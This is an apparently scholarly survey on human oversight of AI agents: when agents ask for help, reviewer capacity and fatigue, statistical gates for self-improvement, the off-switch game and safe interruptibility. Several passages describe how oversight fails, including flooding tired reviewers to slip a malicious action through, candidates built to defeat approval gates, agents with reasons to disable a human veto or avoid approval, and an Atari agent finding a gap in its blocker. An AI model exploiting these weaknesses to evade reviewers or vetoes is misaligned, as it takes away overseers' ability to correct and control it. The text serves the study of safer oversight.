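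KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Developers first collect calibration cases, in which they know the right option, and record the probability the model gave it. If they have 99 such cases and want a 90% guarantee, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 0.25. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

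The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. The probability that the model gives to the new case's right option is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the right option is kept. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest probability that the model gave to a right step in each sequence.

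The guarantee's main advantage over Chow's rule is that it does not require accurate probabilities. With a bad model, more options survive, so the robot asks the person more often. However, the guarantee does not limit the number of questions, and it guarantees task completion only if the person always picks the right option and the robot carries it out properly.

It also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. An airline that calibrated its agent in spring couldn't rely on the threshold during a winter storm. Retraining also makes the threshold unreliable, because it was set using the old model's probabilities. An agent that gets new weights every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, would need to be recalibrated for each version.

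Even when these assumptions hold, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 95% of an airline's requests are routine and the right option survives in 95% of those, the overall rate is above 90% even if the right option never survives in the other 5%, which might all be bereavement requests. The guarantee also treats putting a metal bowl in the microwave and choosing the wrong brand of cola as equal failures, so a developer who cares about severe mistakes needs a stricter guarantee for the actions that can cause them.

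### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees learn what works by trying actions, which is unacceptable if one of those actions is deleting the airline's booking records. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. The agent's success is measured as its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of getting through each step safely. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

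The first result is that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This is because there is always another unfamiliar situation, and nothing the agent has learned so far is guaranteed to apply to it.

Under some further conditions, they give an algorithm that asks the mentor in a share of steps that falls towards zero over time, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. One condition is that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations. If the mentor would rebook a passenger in one case, rebooking must be nearly as safe in a very similar case. Another is that the mentor's decision rule comes from a family simple enough for an ordinary online learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. For the broader of the two families they consider, an opponent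 must also not be free to choose the order in which situations arrive.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. The learner proposes an action, and the agent asks the mentor if the present situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. As the mentor's answers cover more of the situations that occur, the agent asks less often. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, an agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the share of steps on which it asks would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Where situations can differ in many independent ways, covering them takes far more answers, so the share may fall much more slowly.

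*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, extends the result to settings where an action affects later situations, sometimes irreversibly. The agent's total reward again approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. This matters for an airline agent because cancelling a ticket changes every later step of the conversation.

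I expect an airline would have trouble with the similarity condition, because two tickets can be identical except for one letter in the fare code, with only one of them refundable. An agent that treats them as alike will give one passenger the answer that was right for the other. The promise that an agent becomes as safe as its mentor is also limited, because such an agent still makes the mentor's mistakes. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy stays the same. When the airline changes its refund rules, answers given before the change no longer show what the mentor would do now.

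### When there are not enough reviewers

In all these results, the person can answer as many questions as the agent asks. An airline with four people on its refunds desk doesn't have that capacity. If one employee is the best judge of every kind of request, a rule that considers each case separately will send that employee every request.

DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, accounts for people's limited capacity by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work. It estimates how likely the model and each person are to be right on each case. A solver then looks for the assignment that maximizes the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's capacity. Suppose an employee has time to review only one of two requests. On the first, the agent is right 60% of the time and the employee 90%. On the second, the figures are 50% and 95%. Review adds 30 percentage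 points on the first request and 45 on the second, so the employee should get the second. When capacity is limited, each review displaces another, so the decision to ask must account for the lost benefit of that other review as well as the employee's time.

DeCCaF can also give more weight to expensive mistakes. In the main setting of the fraud detection tests, wrongly refusing an honest application for a bank account cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision per case, while many earlier methods needed every analyst's decision on every case. Across the tests, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

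That saving comes from simulations. Alves and colleagues used nine synthetic analysts and generated their errors with a formula based on the details of each application. They fixed the workloads in advance, giving roughly a tenth of the cases to each analyst and a tenth to the model. The experiment therefore tests who should get which case, not how many cases people should get. Each analyst's accuracy on a given case also did not depend on how many others they had already reviewed.

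### When reviewers tire

People's accuracy changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also searched a set of image labels and found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. These cases show that such declines happen even on easy work, but not how common they are.

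Because people tire, an agent has to plan its escalations ahead: asking a question now makes the person's later answers less reliable. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for this in a system called FALCON. They assume that a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. Only cases that the person handles count towards fatigue. In a session of 100 cases with one of their example settings, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases, drops to 85% after about 38 and is close to 70% after 80.

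FALCON bases its decision on the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. It learns by reinforcement, earning a reward for each correct decision, whoever makes it. A penalty grows during training if the system uses the person more or less than a set budget. In the largest test, the model was right on about 65% of images. The simulated people's accuracy peaked at between 80% and 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%, so the same image could be worth escalating early in a session but not late.

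Across four sets of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than earlier methods at any given split of work between model and person. It also did better when Zhang and colleagues tested it on particular fatigue patterns without retraining it for them. But the people were again simulated, and their fatigue curves came from the same formula in training and in testing. Their errors were random, so a blurred image was no harder for them than a clear one. They recovered only between sessions, so a short break within a session had no effect.

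Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right, rather than assuming a particular curve, and compares the person's current reliability with the model's. It beat ordinary learning to defer on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech, in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. Some of those changes followed the records of real annotators. However, the system learns whether the person was right only on cases that it deferred and that somebody then checked. If it stops deferring to a tired employee, it gets no evidence that they have recovered until it tries them again. Feedback can also arrive too late to show how tired the employee is now. An airline, for example, may not discover a wrongly refused refund until the passenger complains weeks later.

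### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to an agent that runs commands and edits files. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person as permission prompts. The person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of prompts they have had so far:

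r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C prompts, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, each further prompt lowers the chance of catching one by a fixed amount, the slope, until the chance reaches its minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

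Dangerous actions can get through if the guard allows them without review or if a tired reviewer approves them. A lower threshold reduces the first failure and increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions at many thresholds and three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
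|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 42% of dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates 64% of all actions, and 57% get through when it escalates everything. Turan counted letting through the worst kind of action as 50 times as bad as a needless prompt. Under this weighting, escalating almost everything was best if the reviewer never tired.

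More escalation does harm in this model because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. For example, 20 dangerous actions might be mixed evenly among 80 harmless ones, with a capacity of 25. If all 100 go to the reviewer, average reliability is about 56%, and roughly 9 of the 20 dangerous actions get through. If a guard lets 60 of the harmless actions and 2 of the dangerous ones go ahead, the reviewer sees only 38 actions and catches 95% of the dangerous ones among them. About 3 dangerous actions then get through, including the 2 that the guard missed. But if the guard had let 10 dangerous actions through along with the 60 harmless ones, the airline would have done better to escalate everything.

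The model also limits the earlier calculation, in which a review broke even at a miss rate of 70%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer reaches that rate at the 60th prompt. The agent should become more selective about asking for review well before then, because once the reviewer's reliability starts to fall, each prompt makes all later reviews less reliable too.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, again with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% resisted the attack until about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time against either guard because the reviewer had reached the floor.

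All of these results come from a simulation with no real reviewers, and the curve follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed. Turan labelled the 125 actions alone and deliberately included many hard cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. Turan also reports a multi-rater kappa of 0.52 for agreement about which actions are risky, but the three raters were simulated by giving a language model a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict personality. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among people could be higher or lower.

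Turan expects more misses in practice than in the simulation, since even a fresh reviewer makes mistakes. On the other hand, the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Turan proposes a study that would fit r(ℓ) to real people reviewing agents' actions. Until someone does this, a developer can use the model to see why a limit on prompts might help, but has no good way to tell whether the limit should be 10 a day or 50.

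## Theory: how far any check on an agent's changes can be trusted

Every change gate has to decide whether a proposed agent q is better than the current agent p. Their true scores, J(q) and J(p), measure how well each would do on everything it would meet after release, so there may be no way to compute them. The gate V must still stop and return an answer, either V(p, q) = 1 to accept the change or V(p, q) = 0 to reject it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements (no false accepts) and complete if it accepts all of them (no false rejects).

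### Accepting only proven improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest design, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a routine for doing its task, a routine that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the value of each outcome. The searcher tries rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a certain rewrite now has higher expected value than leaving the code alone. The program then makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for longer, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

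Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Moser and colleagues show that, for a simple score, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. An airline couldn't prove even that the rule "confirm before any cancellation" helps, because the proof would need axioms about how customers respond to being asked, and nobody can write those down. Schmidhuber argues that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but people often adopt changes on weaker evidence. Developers of working agents do this when they compare the old and new versions on test conversations.

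### Why no automatic gate is always right

Moser and colleagues prove that no program can be a sound and complete gate for every possible agent. In their main example, an agent's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise its score is 0. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, and suppose that a perfect gate V exists. Someone can then write an agent q that works as follows:

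1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate makes a false accept. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate makes a false reject. Either way the gate is wrong, so no perfect gate exists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result, guarantees that a program like q, which contains a test of itself, exists. The same argument works for any score that depends only on an agent's behaviour, provided some behaviour scores higher than another.

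Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit bad candidate, and they extend it to other kinds of gate. If the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, the proposer can offer a q that is good unless the gate picks it, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate that flips coins were wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal, a slower program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

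This worst-case result doesn't show how often a real gate errs. Real proposals rarely contain a copy of the gate. A more realistic danger is that the proposer learns to predict the gate from its past decisions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies a simplified model in which candidates can have quirks that change their scores on particular test tasks but not their true value. A proposer that sees only past accept and reject decisions can exploit these quirks. It will almost certainly get a false accept eventually unless the gate's evidence threshold grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

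### What limits on testing restore

The proof relies on agents that can run without a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate is possible if developers limit the time for each test, the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate then tests every proposal and picks one that beats the current agent, if there is one. This removes the problem caused by q, which has to run the whole gate before it can answer. Because the gate tests each candidate for up to the full time limit, q runs out of time and scores 0.

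However, the gate is now perfect only for the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. Suppose an airline tests its agent on ten kinds of request and allows one minute for each. The first version handles all ten correctly but takes two minutes for each, because it looks up the fare rules. Each update makes the agent answer one more kind of request quickly and correctly, but get another kind wrong.

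| Version | Right within a minute | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the agent ends up correct half as often as before. Nobody has tried to deceive the gate, and no candidate contains a copy of it. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

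A test result can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check permissions before acting. Some edits saved time by storing an earlier permission decision, and these passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw a permission without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 runs, selection by the old scores kept an unsafe program, even though the archive held a correct one each time. Updating the scores reduced that number to 0 on the main tests and 3 on a separate set.

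Rejecting bad proposals can still leave an unsafe agent running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program after a rejection left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the original, correct program fixed them all. So a developer also has to decide what should run when the current program and its proposed replacements all fail.

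### Whether a human approver escapes the proof

Moser and colleagues write that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure that always finishes. They call this a design lesson rather than a loophole. They do not claim that a person can judge changes reliably, and that does not follow from their theorems.

The further limits below are inferences from their work, not results they prove. If the approver accepts every change that raises the test score, the person and the test together form an automatic gate, and the theorem applies again. That approver would also accept all five updates in the table. A person adds protection only by using something the test leaves out, for instance by reading the slow replies and noticing that they were right. If a computer could in principle simulate the approver, the construction of q would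 work against the approver too. A proposer that can learn to predict a program from its decisions may also be able to learn to predict a person from theirs.

### Picking winners from noisy tests

A gate can also make the wrong decision by chance alone. Suppose an airline runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same 200 conversations, and in 36 of them one version succeeds and the other fails. If the two versions are equally good, each of those 36 conversations is equally likely to favor either one. The measured gain in success rate then has a standard error of √36 / 200, or 3 percentage points.

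A greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the measured score, will accept nearly half of all changes that have no real effect. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the rate as (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance that the old and new scores tie. A stricter gate splits the test cases in half and requires that neither half gets worse and at least one improves. It still accepts up to a third of the changes that have no real effect.

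The problem gets worse when the gate picks the best of several candidates. Suppose ten changes have no real effect, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. On average, the best of them will appear to gain about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points. *SAGE* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse, in which a gate keeps edits that are lucky rather than better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares rules for accepting changes, including one that chooses the winner on half of the test cases and accepts it only if it also beats the current agent on the other half. This reduces the problem because luck on the first half doesn't raise the winner's score on the second.

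Mistakes also add up over time. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of harmful changes and meets fifty of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92,

assuming that the errors are independent. To reduce this to 5%, the gate could accept only about 0.1% of harmful changes. With a standard error of 3 points, it would have to require a measured gain of 9.3 points instead of 4.9. A change that truly adds 6 points would then pass only 14% of the time, compared with 64% before.

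### Statistical acceptance rules

*PACE* (2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on each test case where the old and new versions differ. The stake grows by half if the new version does better on that case, and halves otherwise. To keep the error rate to at most 5%, the test accepts the change only once the stake reaches 20. A worthless change leaves the stake unchanged on average, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it.

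Because the betting test allows checking at any time, it needs stronger evidence to accept a change than a test with a fixed number of cases. If the new version wins 24 of the airline's 36 cases, an ordinary one-sided test fixed at 36 cases accepts it at the 5% level. The betting test ends with a stake of about 4, so it rejects the change unless the stake reached 20 earlier.

In *PACE*'s experiments, a greedy gate accepted an average of 13.3 to 20.7 changes per run. Repeating the comparisons with the model's randomness turned off showed that 72–100% of these changes were false improvements. The statistical gates all accepted fewer than one change per run. The greedy gate's mistakes reduced true accuracy by 4.9 points on the smallest model but caused no net loss on the largest. The *PACE* gate kept accuracy at its starting level, so this experiment is better evidence that the gate avoids bad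 changes than that it finds good ones.

A change can also pass a statistical test and still be too small to matter. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the lower end of the estimated range for the gain to clear a practical margin on at least one goal. The evidence must also rule out more than a small loss on every protected measure, such as wrongful cancellations at an airline. The rule also subtracts an allowance for evaluator error. For example, if the measured gain is 6 points, the allowance for noise is 4.9 and the evaluator might overrate the new version by 1, the remaining gain is 0.1 points, which would not clear a margin of 2.

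*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate, TRUST, that limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. The paper calls this share the false evolution rate, and counts a change as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen amount ε. TRUST also uses bets, but the stake it requires falls as it accepts more changes, because one bad change is a smaller share of a longer list. With the paper's settings and an equal share of the error budget for each of 30 rounds, TRUST requires a stake of 100 to accept the first change, 50 for the second and 33 for the third. A language model can move some of the budget towards promising candidates before they are tested, but the guarantee does not depend on its judgement.

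TRUST also corrects for reused test data. Later proposals draw on feedback from earlier tests, so the agent may do better on those cases than on new ones. The gate allows for this by raising the score a candidate has to beat by

ζβ,

where ζ is the chance that the next test case has already been used and β is the assumed size of the advantage. With ε at 10 points, the gate looks for evidence that the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the current agent. If every case has been used before, their setting of β changes this to less than 8 points worse. Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for estimating β from data, and the guarantee holds only if the real advantage is no larger than they assume.

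The table compares TRUST with other gates, averaging results over the six combinations of two language models and three benchmarks (two for question answering and one for programming). The two SGM gates limit the chance of any false accept across all rounds.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 46% | 51% |
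| PACE | 22.4 | 1% | 8% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 3% | 14% |

TRUST did best on average, but only by 1.2 points over the greedy gate, which did better in two of the six combinations. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as its largest fall in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate. Gao, Qi and Cui measured real improvement on 300 held-out examples, so small gains and losses are uncertain there too. Their formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings they used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more.

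None of these rules can correct a test that measures the wrong thing. More conversations would reduce the noise in the airline's one-minute test, but the test would still count every slow, correct reply as a failure. A developer also needs a way to undo the change after a false accept, which is why Wang and Qi measured both verifier strength and ease of rollback on their platform.

### When an agent has reason to keep a human veto

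An approval gate offers no protection if the agent can bypass it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would choose to leave a human veto in place. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it is unsure of U. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

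Suppose an airline agent wants to cancel a booking. A correct cancellation is worth 10 to the customer and a wrong one −30. If the agent is 80% sure, acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the reviewer stops every wrong cancellation. A reviewer who is wrong a fraction e of the time reduces this to 8 − 14e, so the agent should wait only if e is below 43%.

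| How sure the agent is | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect reviewer | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

The more confident an agent becomes, the more accurate people must be for it to have a reason to keep their veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A completely certain agent has reason to defer only to a person who never errs. Learning should normally make an agent more confident, and so weaken its reason to keep the veto.

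The agent's incentive to bypass a reviewer also depends on the type of error the reviewer makes. In this model, the agent gains by bypassing a reviewer only if the reviewer blocks good actions. A reviewer who approves everything gives the agent no reason to bypass them, because the agent loses nothing by waiting, but that reviewer doesn't protect anyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

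Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply this chance rises with U. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large if the agent is unsure and the person's decisions track their own interests. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if those overrulings happened at random.

Developers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. The model also treats the person's decision as the agent's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the agent each see only part of the situation, the agent can have a reason to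 disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Simple remedies, such as telling the person more, may make this worse.

Uncertainty may not be the only way to make an agent accept correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes work by Nayebi that instead ranks an agent's goals in strict order of priority. But these results concern agents with specified goals and beliefs. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no result settles whether training produces agents that accept correction or resist it.

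### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

A learning agent might also learn to avoid the veto without reasoning about it, because interruptions reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it indoors, so it earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

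Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. At first, the agent has to ignore some interruptions so it can still explore, but the chance that it obeys one rises towards 100%.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. A forced shutdown doesn't change which next action is best, so Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is forced, so reward lost to interruptions affects its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen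 without the interruption.

They leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly can be fixed as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible in its standard form, though a simple change sometimes helps. This gap matters because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language-model agents. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, an assumption that fails if the agent can cancel a ticket that nobody can reissue. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers several agents learning together, where interruptions can change what they learn jointly.

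In the off-switch game, the agent infers from a veto that its action was probably bad, whereas under safe interruptibility it should learn nothing from the veto. An airline that trains its agent on refused cancellations is using the veto as information, and the agent may learn to propose fewer wrong cancellations. But if the reward also falls whenever a person steps in, the agent may learn to avoid asking for approval. For example, it might move a passenger to a worthless standby ticket because only cancellations need approval.

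## Experiments on agents trained by human correction

In most experiments with human supervisors, a person steps in when the agent is about to go wrong, and the aim is for the agent to learn from what the person did. Some of these experiments also record how much of the person's time this took. Orseau and Armstrong had the opposite aim and wanted an agent to learn nothing from being interrupted.

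### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents on three Atari games without a single catastrophe. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a second model, the Blocker, on the record of blocked and permitted actions to make the same decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

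Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the experiments treated one event in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well.

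In a comparison run where nobody blocked the agent, it never stopped causing catastrophes, even though it lost a large number of points for each one. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. When they switched learning off and had the agent always take its preferred action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. So an agent that continues to learn may need its safeguards long after it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

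The method failed in one game, *Road Runner*. Agents can learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker's 20,000 training frames probably contained nothing similar, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

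The agent found a gap in the Blocker by trying actions at random and keeping what scored well, with no plan to fool anyone. The *Pong* Blocker had no such gap, and it worked on several other agents without retraining, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### What the watching would cost on harder tasks

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

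C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophic one. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The total is this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. They estimate that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year.

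By this formula, gathering examples of an agent's remaining mistakes takes more human time as the agent improves. Suppose an airline's agent attempts a disastrous cancellation once in 10,000 conversations, and an employee needs two minutes to read each one. Collecting 120 examples would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. Saunders and colleagues suggest training on an agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes, and calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. But the program that decides when to call would have to detect every new kind of catastrophe.

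The chosen catastrophes were also easy to judge, and the overseer could avert each one at the last moment without any skill at the game. Many of an airline's mistakes can't be averted that late, because a wrong promise early in a conversation may leave no good action later.

### Who decides when the person takes over

Saunders and colleagues needed someone to watch everything. In robotics, researchers have tried two ways of deciding when a person should take the controls.

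In the original DAgger, the teacher labels situations that the learner has reached, and the teacher is often not in control while doing so. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the labels worse, because a driver who turns the wheel and feels no response, or feels it only some of the time, starts to overcorrect. In their version, the person watches the robot and decides when to intervene. They take over when it gets into danger, keep full control until it is safe again and then hand control back. Only the recovery is used as training data.

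Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started with 10,000 recorded human actions and collected up to 10,000 more. On five test layouts, the car trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. With ordinary DAgger, the car had one collision and left the road once. With copying alone, it had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues say the results have limited statistical significance because the car drove so little. They also warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

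Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to identify when the robot was likely to need help. They trained several networks at once and measured how much the networks' proposed actions differed. They averaged this disagreement over the last quarter of the person's takeovers and used the average as a threshold. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often when it started in a situation above the threshold as when it started below it.

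*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot use such signals to ask for help itself. The robot hands over control when a situation is novel (its networks disagree) or risky (it estimates a low chance of finishing the task). The risk test is needed because some familiar steps remain difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The supervisor sets a budget for help, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets both thresholds from the situations the robot has already encountered. The robot must meet a stricter standard to regain control, which prevents it from switching back and forth.

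### Measuring the supervisor's burden

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I).

C is the number of times the person takes over during an attempt at the task, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of steps the person performs at each takeover. L and I are counted in steps of the robot's clock. The next table gives averages for successful attempts while a simulated robot learned to put a ring on a peg. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts the person would act differently.

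| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them longest. By the formula, its burden is 0.88L + 43.6, compared with 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so it is lighter only if each switch takes more than about 38 steps. That is plausible for someone who has to stop writing a report, but not for someone already holding the controls. ThriftyDAgger's robot also received more than twice as much teaching per attempt as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its higher success rate.

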